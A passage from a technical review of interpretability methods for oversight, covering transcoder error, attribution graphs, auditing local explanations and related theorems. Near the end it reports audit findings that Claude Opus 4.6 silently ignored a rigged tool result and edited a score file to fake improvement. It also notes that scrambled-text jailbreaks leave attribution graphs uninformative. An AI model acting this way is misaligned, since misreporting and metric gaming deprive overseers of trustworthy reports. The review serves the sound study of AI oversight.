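This calculation leaves out the correction needed to recover the exact activation. The dictionary explains 93 percent of the variance, so the typical error is about a quarter the size of the activation. If the error is spread evenly over the activation's 768 numbers, correcting each number takes about 1.9 fewer bits than describing it directly, which saves around 1,470 bits in total. The code takes 1,405 bits, so the code and correction together are hardly shorter than a direct description of the activation. This rough estimate suggests that the code is short mainly because it leaves out the error.

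At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, which would make it a list of local explanations. Only one feature would be active at a time, but identifying it would take 1,999 bits and recording its strength would take another 7. The paper gives 13,993 bits, which comes from multiplying these two numbers instead of adding them.

Training that rewards only sparsity pushes dictionaries toward separate features for combinations of concepts. Suppose two unrelated concepts, A and B, are each present in 10 percent of inputs. A dictionary could have one feature for each, or three features for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-feature version has fewer active features on average, 0.19 instead of 0.20, but it takes slightly more bits to record which features are active, 0.95 instead of 0.94. If A and B occurred together in 5 percent of inputs,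 the three features would take only 0.86 bits, fewer than the two-feature version. When Ayonrinde and colleagues chose dictionaries for handwritten digits by total description length, the one they selected had features for pen strokes that many digits share, while sparser dictionaries had features that looked like whole digits.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a similar failure for parameter decomposition. One could invent a separate component for every training example and choose its weights so that the model gives the right output for that example. This decomposition would be perfectly accurate on the training data but reveal nothing about how the model works. Their method rules it out by removing components adversarially, because the invented components would spoil one another's outputs whenever several were present. In their tests, the method used between 6,500 and 7,000 components even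 when they varied the number available by a factor of eight, while transcoders used nearly all their features at every dictionary size.

Dictionaries also take a lot of computation to train. According to Shi and colleagues, Google's first Gemma Scope release, with more than 400 dictionaries, used over 20 percent of the computation that went into training GPT-3. Cross-layer transcoders take especially large amounts of computation for deep models because each feature needs an output direction for its own layer and every later one. Going from 20 layers to 40 raises the number of layer pairs to connect from 210 to 820. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes single-layer dictionaries for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest, with 270 million and 1 billion.

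### How much transcoders miss

Ameisen and colleagues measured the normalised error of their cross-layer transcoders, where zero is a perfect match. The largest transcoder for their 18-layer test model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and an error of about 11.5 percent. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active, and an error of 21.7 percent. The transcoder for the more capable model thus had nearly twice the error, even though it had more features and more of them were active.

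These errors matter more when the transcoder replaces every block at once, because later layers then receive activations unlike those in its training data. The 18-layer replacement matched the original's next token only about half the time, but that test was deliberately hard. The researchers kept only prompts that the model completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Agreement on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens, should be higher. A November 2026 review by Barez and colleagues still gives the 50 percent figure.

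Most newer transcoders have been for small or specialised models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports that its transcoders explain 70 to 80 percent of the variance in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Training one for the Llama model took 17 hours on eight GPUs. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) replaced attention layers as well as the other blocks. The average size of the error was less than 30 percent of that of the output in every layer, and the explained variance was above 60 percent.

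Measures like these can produce very different results for the same replacement. Suppose a layer's output is always either 9 or 11, and the replacement always outputs 10. Its error is only a tenth of the output's average size, but it explains none of the variance, because its output stays the same when the layer's output changes between inputs.

The kind of computation also affects the error. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders for FLUX.1, a text-to-image model, and found consistently lower errors for the blocks that process text than for those that process the image. According to the paper, this is because the text blocks mostly pass the prompt's features along, while the image blocks do most of the combining of text and image features.

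A more direct test measures how much worse the model predicts text with its activations or weights replaced. Bushnaq and colleagues express this loss as the share of training computation at which the original model performed equally well. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million features reduced its performance to the level it had reached after 10 percent of its training computation. For their own decomposition of a much smaller model, the figure was 27 percent with random removals and 8 to 12 percent with only the important pieces kept. The comparison is loose because models improve at different rates during training, but it shows that a seemingly small error can undo most of a model's training.

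### Restoring the output with error terms

An attribution graph avoids this loss because its error terms add back whatever the transcoder missed. They would restore the output even if the dictionary had no features, since each error term would then equal a block's whole output. An exact match on a prompt is therefore no evidence that the features explain anything. The error terms are the correction described above, and the analyst must compute them again for every prompt.

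In the graph, error terms feed into features and outputs, but nothing feeds into them, so an analyst can't trace a cause back past one. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model refusing a malware request that was written in scrambled capitals and misspelled words. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. Such gaps are a serious weakness for oversight, because people who try to get past a model's safeguards often use unusual text.

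Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. The completeness score is the share of input to the graph's nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of error terms, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence along complete paths, from the prompt's tokens to the output, that never passes through an error term. If 20 percent of the input to every node comes from error terms, the completeness score is 0.8. If every path also has three steps, the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51, because the 20 percent loss applies at each step.

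Ameisen and colleagues compare two kinds of transcoder, each with 10 million features, on the 18-layer model:

| | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

Most of the cross-layer transcoder's large advantage in replacement score comes from its shorter paths. Raising each completeness score to the power of the path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores. Some of the shortening may misrepresent the model, because a cross-layer transcoder can merge steps that the model carries out separately, as in the Copenhagen example. *CLT-Forge* reports higher scores for its small models, about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement.

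Making a graph small enough to read loses more accuracy. For one acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, compared with 0.70 for 55 nodes and 0.58 for 27. Shi and colleagues cite a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which researchers judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### What is in the error

Some of this loss comes from sharing a vocabulary and some from imperfect training. The loss from sharing is the part that would remain even with the best possible dictionary of that size, if the same dictionary had to be used for every input. The rest arises because training didn't produce the best dictionary.

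*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of accuracy lost in training. It tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, so the right dictionary was known in advance. Each autoencoder had exactly 3,200 features. When every direction was equally common, three of the designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9 percent of them, so a nearly perfect dictionary existed and the other three missed it. When some directions were much more common than others, all four designs found mainly the most common ones.

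Training also loses some accuracy because some features are never active and the penalty on activity shrinks feature activations. Researchers can reduce all of these losses without giving up a shared dictionary.

A dictionary trained on many subjects can represent one of them less accurately than a dictionary trained on that subject alone. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 only on clinical text and compared their dictionaries with the general ones from Gemma Scope. The clinical dictionaries left smaller errors on clinical text, and a linear formula could predict less of the remaining error. The general dictionaries had therefore missed some structure that they could in principle have represented, apparently because they used their features for other subjects. A larger general dictionary might capture it too. An analyst could instead use a separate dictionary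 for each subject, but would then have to match features between dictionaries to compare a medical answer with a legal one.

It is less clear whether a large enough dictionary could capture everything. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which Engels and colleagues tried to predict an autoencoder's error from the original activation with a linear formula. The formula's R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 for the error itself and from 0.70 to 0.95 for its squared size. The predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionaries grew with the number of active features held fixed, but the rest stayed roughly constant. The same tokens tended to be difficult for both small and large dictionaries.

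For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the share of variance that a dictionary with D features left unexplained followed the curve

0.186 + 2.708 · D^(−0.317)

According to this formula, increasing the dictionary from about 16,000 features to a million reduces the unexplained share only from 31 to 22 percent. The share would never fall below 18.6 percent, however large the dictionary. That limit is extrapolated beyond the sizes tested, and other training methods might not have it.

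Part of each activation may lack the structure that a sparse dictionary can use. Another study that Shi and colleagues review compared activations from GPT-2 with random data of the same dimension. According to its fitted curves, doubling the dictionary reduces the error by about 16 percent on the activations but by only 3 percent on the random data. If a network's activations include a component like the random data, larger dictionaries will hardly reduce the error on that component. That error would come from requiring a sparse shared code, and better training wouldn't remove it. The size of the error wouldn't show how much the missing component matters, because variance is a poor guide to importance, as with the J-space.

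### Connections between features

Knowing the features is not enough to read a network like a program. An analyst also needs to know how each feature affects the others, ideally from connections that are the same for every input. For a cross-layer transcoder, the virtual weight from a source feature s to a later target feature t is

V(s→t) = eₜ · Σ dₛ(ℓ), summed over the layers ℓ from the source up to the target

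As in the attribution graphs, dₛ(ℓ) is what the source adds at layer ℓ and eₜ is the target's input direction. The formula leaves out attention, which varies between prompts.

The three arrows at 120 degrees show how a virtual weight can be meaningless. If one feature writes along the first arrow and a later feature reads along the second, their virtual weight is −0.5, even if the concepts are unrelated. The arrows have to overlap because there are three of them in a plane. Shi and colleagues give a general lower bound. If d directions of length one share m dimensions, the squares of their overlaps add up to at least

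d(d − m)/m

For the three arrows, the bound is 1.5, exactly the sum of the squares of their six overlaps of −0.5. For 4,096 directions in 256 dimensions, it is 61,440, or 15 per direction. Virtual weights use separate directions for writing and reading, so the bound doesn't apply to them directly, but they also have too many directions in too few dimensions.

Ameisen and colleagues try to filter out this interference by taking into account which features occur together. They start with the expected residual attribution (ERA), the average effect of the source on inputs where the target is active, counting other inputs as zero. In the formulas, aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the two features, E is an average over the data, and 1(aₜ > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise:

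ERA = V(s→t) · E[ 1(aₜ > 0) · aₛ ]

Weak activations are often harder to interpret, so the target-weighted version, TWERA, gives more weight to inputs where the target is strongly active:

TWERA = V(s→t) · E[ aₛ aₜ ] / E[ aₜ ]

Suppose a target has a virtual weight of 2 from feature A, which is never active when the target is, and 0.5 from feature B, which has an activation of 3 whenever the target is active. The TWERA is 0 for A and 1.5 for B. In the 18-layer model, many of the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games connected it to unrelated concepts. More of its connections made sense when they were ranked by TWERA.

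But some connections with tiny virtual weights also moved to the top of the ranking, so the ranking reflected which features occur together as well as how strongly they are connected. TWERA can also miss suppression. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. If the suppression always works, the two kinds of feature are never active together, and TWERA gives a score of zero to a connection that the model depends on.

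### Writing out a one-layer model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a model small enough for them to examine every connection. It has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, 256-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its block of neurons with a transcoder of 4,096 features and calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs, including those through each attention head, for a total of about 331 million weights.

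The number grows about a hundredfold because the original model stores these connections in compressed form. A table of direct connections from 5,120 inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions) to 4,096 outputs has about 21 million entries. The model produces them by multiplying two smaller tables that have 2.4 million entries in total. With an error term for the transcoder, the expanded version gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

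The word "ACETYLCHOLINE" illustrates the problem. The model completes it by predicting "E" after "IN", but the strongest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make the predictions worse. The model still predicts "E" because its three paths to the output make different mistakes. The direct path favours "Mrs", the attention path "ely" and the path through the neurons "ATION", but all three also give "E" a fairly high score, so it has the highest total.

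To find such connections systematically, Turner and colleagues measure two properties. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight w from a source with activation s to an output token with probability p, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² · E[ s² p(1 − p) ]

With s = 1, a weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of 0.5 has an effectiveness of 0.5. A weight of 4 towards a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of only 0.0008, because the token is very unlikely with or without the connection. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is like the second case, with an effectiveness about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective connections from "IN".

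A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in prediction loss when the researchers remove it. A negative value means the model predicts better without the weight. Helpfulness measures a weight's value more directly, but for many kinds of weight, calculating it for every weight takes too much compute, so they estimated it for random samples.

Large virtual weights did not reliably indicate either property. A feature for Chinese text had its strongest connections to parts of Chinese characters, but a feature for the ends of French words had its strongest connections to Arabic script. Another feature was active on new lines in computer code, although its largest positive direct weights came from positions in the text. Attention almost exactly cancelled the contribution from each position, so position had little overall effect on the feature.

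Effectiveness was a better guide to whether a weight was helpful. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, and the best of them were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight in the sample. But helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, so no effectiveness cutoff separates them.

Most of the expanded version's 331 million weights could be removed with little effect on its predictions. Removing the least effective 70 percent increased the prediction loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent increased it by less than 0.1. (For comparison, the trained model's loss is 3.38 nats, and giving every token equal probability would result in a loss of 8.32.) But the remaining 15 percent is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Cutting the expanded version down to the size of the original made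 its predictions much worse.

In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent were helpful on average. The share was still tens of percent when counting only weights whose helpfulness was statistically clear, which amounts to tens of millions of weights in a one-layer model. Many of these help very little. About 2.4 percent of the weights would keep 90 percent of the total helpfulness in the sample, but keeping 99 percent would take 13.6 percent. These figures add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so removing many together could do more damage.

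Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference is "necessary but not sufficient" for reading a model's general mechanisms. They doubt that a better way to rank the weights would help much, because so many of them are helpful. They hope for a better basis, a different set of units in which the same computation needs fewer connections. For example, if 100 French word endings each make 200 French word beginnings more likely, direct connections between tokens require 20,000 weights. A single unit for "French" would need only 300, 100 leading in and 200 leading out.

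If such a basis exists, much of the remaining density comes from the choice of units, and a shared description could avoid it. The transcoder could improve, since some of its features still respond to unrelated things. But better features wouldn't eliminate interference, because the model would still have to pass them through 256 dimensions. The connection from "IN" to "utions" runs directly between tokens and involves no learned features. An explanation of a single prompt can ignore most of these connections, because few of the features they join are active there. Attribution graphs were originally drawn separately for each prompt to avoid interference.

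## Whether local explanations can be checked

A reader who didn't produce a local explanation may have no way to tell whether it is accurate. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a team debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a loan applicant. A provider whose interests oppose the reader's can shape an explanation in its own favor. Even if the provider is honest, the reader may want to know what the explanation implies about the next input.

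### Auditing without access to the model

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg worked out how much data an outside auditor would need. Their auditor receives n inputs drawn at random from real data, the classifier's decision on each, and a local explanation of each decision. Each explanation is again a region R_x with a simple classifier g_x. A regulator might collect such records from a company that screens job applications. The auditor can't choose the inputs or look inside the model.

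The auditor first sets a tolerance γ for the local loss L(x), which is the share of inputs in the region on which g_x and the network disagree. The aim is to estimate how many explanations reach or exceed it:

L_γ = Pr[ L(x) ≥ γ ]

An average loss would be less useful, because it can't distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

To test an explanation, the auditor needs other inputs that fall in its region. The difficulty of the audit therefore depends on the locality λ, the smallest probability mass of any explained region. Suppose the auditor has 10,000 inputs and each region has a mass of one in a million. A region then contains 0.01 other inputs on average, so about 99 percent of the explanations can't be tested, and about 100 can be tested once. If each region had a mass of 1 percent, the auditor could test every explanation on about 100 other inputs.

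Pooling the 100 single tests doesn't determine L_γ. With γ = 0.2, L_γ is 0 if every explanation is wrong on 10 percent of its region, and 0.2 if a fifth of the explanations are each wrong on half of its region and the rest are perfect. About 10 of the 100 tests fail in either case. Regions with two test inputs would help to distinguish the cases, but the auditor can expect fewer than one such region.

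The general proof uses functions that an auditor can't tell apart until a region contains many inputs. Let ε₁ be the permitted error in the threshold γ, ε₂ the permitted error in the estimate, and ε the larger of the two. If ε is below 1/48 and γ is below 1/3, then for every auditor there is a classifier and a set of explanations with locality λ for which the audit fails at least a third of the time whenever

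n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here c₀ and c₁ are constants. The explanations in the proof are as simple as those from Anchors, a box with one answer inside it. There is also an upper bound. An auditor who splits the inputs into two groups, and uses one to test the explanations of the other, can succeed with about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

inputs, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. When the permitted errors are small, both bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

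Accurate explanations may require extremely small regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, with a classifier that outputs −1 on the middle sphere and +1 on the others. Any linear explanation on a ball around a point on the outer sphere is either wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers a region with probability mass at most 3^(1−d). With 50 input variables, that mass is about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. Using the constants in the proof, the lower bound on the number of inputs needed to check explanations this local is above 10¹⁸ for ε = 0.01.

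Some local explanations are broader. The anchors for the re-arrest network described earlier covered 1.1 percent of cases on average, so 10,000 records would provide about 110 tests for an anchor with that coverage. But the method tests image anchors on pictures made by superimposing other images, so the regions these anchors cover contain almost no realistic photos.

Passing the audit would not guarantee that an explanation is trustworthy, since g_x could match the network and still mislead in other ways. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors of complex models need access to the model itself, but leave open what kind of access would be enough.

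### Explanations that repeat

An auditor can also compare inputs that received the same explanation. If a classifier labels a photo "savannah" because it contains a zebra, other photos with that explanation should get the same label. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, turned this into a score for each input:

m(x) = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x) given that e(x′) = e(x) ]

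Here e(x) is the explanation of the prediction f(x). This property is called consistency, but it concerns predictions, not whether an internal feature keeps its meaning.

A second score, sufficiency, counts every input to which an explanation applies, even those that received a different explanation. For the explanation "zebra", it includes a savannah photo that contains a zebra but whose given explanation was a baobab tree. Sufficiency is more useful for predicting what the model will do on the next input. In one test on census records, an anchor with three conditions explained why a model predicted a low income. The conditions held for 1,690 records, and the model predicted a low income for 98 percent of them.

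Neither score is easy to estimate unless explanations recur. With K distinct explanations, the number of inputs that guarantees a mean squared error of at most ε is

n = K · (12/ε) · log(3/ε)

Dasgupta and colleagues estimated the score for decision trees that served as their own explanations, so the true score was 1. For a tree with 2,048 leaves, the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 records. More data doesn't help if every explanation is unique. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that, in this case, an explainer with a score of 1 and another with a score of 0.5 can give identical results on every finite sample.

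The true and estimated scores can be far apart for SHAP values. SHAP values add up to the prediction minus a constant, so two inputs with identical values must have the same prediction, and the true score is 1. But two inputs almost never have identical values, and the estimated score on the census data was 0.02. Keeping only the signs of the five largest values raised the estimate to 0.89. No single way of simplifying the values worked best on all six datasets.

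The test required replacing separate explanations with a limited set that recurs across inputs. This brings back a shared vocabulary, but of explanations rather than internal features. The test can't establish that a recurring explanation refers to the same computation each time.

A high score is also weak evidence of accuracy, because an explainer that only repeated the prediction would score 1. An exact explanation can also fail the test. In the small network, the map x₁ + 3x₂ − 2 is exact at both (0.9, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.42), where the outputs are 1.3 and −0.14. If the sign of the output determines the class, the two inputs have the same exact explanation but different predictions.

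The scores also depend on who is in the data. When Dasgupta and colleagues divided the census records into two groups with different shares of high earners, Anchors had the highest consistency in one group and SHAP in the other. An auditor would have to repeat the test whenever the population changed.

### Predicting the effect of a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than guessing at questions such as whether a higher income would help a rejected applicant. The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction on the reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-variable functions, each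 variable's attribution depends only on its own function.

The theorem also assumes that the input variables are continuous and that some of the reference inputs lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The set of possible models must include simple piecewise-linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent.

A single variable is enough to see the problem. Take the input x = 1 and the reference x = 0, and compare two models:

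p(x) = x

q(x) = 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The models p and q both output 0 at the reference, x = 0, and 1 at the input, x = 1, so completeness gives x an attribution of 1 in each. But a small increase from x = 1 raises p and lowers q. An attribution of zero can also mislead. The function |x − 0.5| has the same value at 0 and 1, so x gets an attribution of zero, even though the function's slope at the input is 1.

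Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any number, some model has that behaviour and that number as its attribution. A user who tries to decide between two behaviours from the attribution alone therefore faces the limit

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the chance of accepting the first behaviour when the model has it, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting the first behaviour when the model has the second. Each is taken for the model that makes it lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both.

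Trained networks might be easier to explain than the worst-case model, so the researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They changed one variable at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

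The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, because they aren't complete. For small enough changes, a gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a variable, and in the example it correctly gives slopes of 1 and −1. Another approach is to attribute the output to groups of variables instead of individual ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a single group of correlated variables can make ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions, but it also gives a positive result for group attributions.

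*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025; another version of *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*) examines what a reader learns from an explanation. The reader starts with every function that could have produced the prediction, then rules out those that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original one. Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which reflects how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

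By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the reader knows only that the function is differentiable, because one can change almost any such function very close to x to give it that gradient and leave the rest as it was. SHAP values and anchors are likewise uninformative about decision trees of unrestricted depth.

The result changes if the reader knows more about the function. For example, if its slope at x is 2 and can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the slope stays between 1 and 3 for the next unit, so raising x by up to one unit raises the output. SHAP values and anchors become informative if the reader knows that the function is a shallow tree. A provider could also attest that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues doubt that local explanations without such additional information could satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act,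 on the right to an explanation.

Under strong enough assumptions, one explanation can show whether a classifier uses a variable. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, consider an auditor who knows that a classifier is linear and that its owner answers truthfully. The auditor submits an input, and the owner returns the closest input that would have received the opposite decision. The difference between the two inputs is a multiple of the classifier's weights, so if the weights are (3, 0, 4), the second entry of the difference is zero, and the auditor can conclude that the classifier ignores the second variable everywhere. Truthful anchors may give the auditor no more information than the prediction alone in the worst case, although they reduced the number of queries in experiments.

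### When methods disagree

Someone who doubts one explanation might compare it with others. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had seen them disagree. Most paid attention to which variables ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of top variables that two explanations have in common:

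agreement = (variables in both top-k lists) / k

The researchers applied this and five stricter or broader measures to six methods. On a news classifier, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10 percent of the top 11 words in the same positions. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked patches in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. But the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank individual pixels, was 0.001. The size of the units being ranked may therefore affect agreement as much as the choice of method does.

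High agreement can also be partly automatic. One dataset, about criminal defendants, had only seven variables, and the researchers compared the top five. Any two lists of five chosen from seven share at least three variables, so this measure can't fall below 0.6.

Disagreement between explanations doesn't show which one is wrong, or that any of them is. SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave x₁ opposite signs in the small network, although both calculations were correct. Krishna and colleagues found no established way of choosing between conflicting explanations. In 86 percent of responses to a later survey, participants used arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no answer.

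*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control during training how much explanation methods will disagree about a model. This may produce models that are easier to explain, but agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are right when developers have trained for it.

### Whether one input is easier to explain than all of them

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) shows that explaining one decision can take more work than explaining a whole model. The result concerns sufficient reasons, which are sets of input variables that fix the prediction whatever values the other variables take. A local sufficient reason does this for one input, and a global one does it for every input.

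A lender might approve anyone who meets at least five of nine criteria. If an applicant meets all nine, any five are a sufficient reason for the approval, so that one decision has 126 equally short explanations. The only global sufficient reason is the full set of nine, because each criterion could decide some application. In general, the number of minimal local reasons can grow almost as fast as 2ⁿ for n variables, but a function that isn't constant has exactly one minimal global reason.

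The table gives the worst-case difficulty of finding the smallest reason and of checking one that someone else proposes:

| | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find, one input | Polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find, all inputs | coNP-complete | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Check, one input | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Check, all inputs | coNP-complete | Polynomial | coNP-complete |

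"Polynomial" means that a computer can solve the problem in a time that grows moderately with the problem's size. Computer scientists believe that the other problems can take exponential time, and that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are the hardest of these. For a neural network, one counterexample is enough to refute a proposed reason, but confirming it can require searching a vast number of inputs, even with access to the weights.

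Global reasons are often too strict to be useful, as with the lender's nine criteria. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) relaxes them by requiring only that the prediction stay the same with a chosen probability, averaged over inputs. Averaging makes the search for reasons much easier.

To see why, take a lender that approves anyone who meets at least one of two criteria, each of which half of applicants meet independently. One applicant fails the first criterion and meets the second. These are the chances that another applicant gets the same decision, depending on which of the criteria have to match:

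| Criteria that match | This applicant | Average over all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 62.5% |
| First only | 50% | 75% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

For this applicant, adding the first criterion makes the explanation worse, and adding the second then makes it perfect. The average, however, never falls when a criterion is added, so an analyst can start with all the variables and remove them one at a time until any further removal would take the average below the chosen level. No smaller selection from the remaining variables can then reach that level.

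Bassan and colleagues prove that the global version of this problem takes polynomial time for any model on a fixed dataset, including a neural network, while the local version is NP-hard. But the global answer may not help the person who asked. The first criterion alone preserves the decision 75 percent of the time on average, but only 50 percent of the time for this applicant.

### What more access allows

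An auditor who can choose the inputs may not need an explanation at all. Bordt and colleagues argue that testing decisions directly is often better than testing explanations. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries such a test requires. Suppose an image classifier's output can't change faster than L per unit of input, and the auditor wants to know whether changing one pixel by up to δ can move the output by at least ε. Random queries never flag an insensitive model, and n of them catch a sensitive one with probability

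1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five queries give a 92 percent chance. If ten pixels can change together, a similar chance takes roughly 20,000 queries. Choosing inputs would also help the auditor check tiny regions, by generating tests inside them. But the local loss counts only realistic data, so the auditor would have to know what realistic inputs in those regions look like.

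A company can keep its model's weights private and still prove that it followed an agreed procedure. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the owner publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. Each explanation comes with a zero-knowledge proof that lets the recipient confirm that the owner ran LIME correctly on the committed model, without learning anything else about the weights. For fully connected ReLU networks, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

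Such a proof shows that an explanation wasn't invented, but it doesn't show that LIME's linear model fits the network. It would be equally valid for a narrow or a wide kernel, even though the two would give different coefficients.

An auditor who has the weights of a ReLU network can recompute the exact linear map for an input and the region where it applies, which avoids fitting error. This check doesn't require other inputs from the same region, so it works even for the digit classifier, where an audit based on samples would fail because nearly every image had its own region.

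An auditor with access to the weights can also test claims about internal causes by changing the activations, as Ameisen and colleagues did for a model adding 36 and 59. Such a test can refute an explanation for the prompt tested, but the result may not hold for other prompts.

In the small network with an extra ReLU on its output, for instance, removing h₁ changed the output on one input but not on another. To predict both results, the auditor needs a rule that covers both inputs: h₁ matters only when 2h₁ is greater than h₂.

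## Which oversight tasks need comparison across inputs

Four common oversight tasks differ in how much of an explanation has to carry over from one input to the next:

| Task | What has to keep its meaning |
|---|---|
| Explaining one output | Only the terms of that explanation, on that input |
| Watching many inputs for a known problem | One concept |
| Searching a model for an unknown problem | Enough concepts to include the problem |
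| Comparing two versions of a model | The same concepts in both versions |

### Explaining one output

While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored what a tool returned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one example. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

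The researchers read the model's activations with a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text. The text suggested that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and later used that result. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends with 91" were active on the original question, and the model attended to them more strongly than to an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output. The autoencoder's text mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive.

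None of this has to hold for any other prompt. The label "ends with 91" comes from a shared dictionary, but it only had to be correct for this prompt, where the analysts could check it against the problem. A claim that Opus 4.6 generally prefers its own arithmetic to its tools would require the same features to have the same function on many prompts.

Finding the cause of an incident can also require comparing inputs. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka, and still did so after researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then examined five transcripts, each involving a different language, and found references to that language in the descriptions well before the model wrote in it. This made them suspect a fault in training. They later found training examples in which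 someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

Interpreting even a single incident may require comparison with other inputs. In the same audit, Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. When Anthropic applied the Jacobian lens, the lens's word list included "manipulation" as the model typed the false values and "realistic" where it decided to make the edit. Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably indicates that the model wanted the data to look plausible. But the same words might appear whenever the model makes up data, including test data that a user has openly requested. Running the lens on such requests would help show whether they do.

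European Union law gives some people a right to an explanation of an individual decision. Article 86 of the AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Data protection law contains a related right for automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that a complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation, but that saying how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. Neither right requires a vocabulary that works for every applicant. But a statement about different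 data concerns a second input, so a map that is exact only at the applicant's own data couldn't support that statement.

### Watching for a known problem

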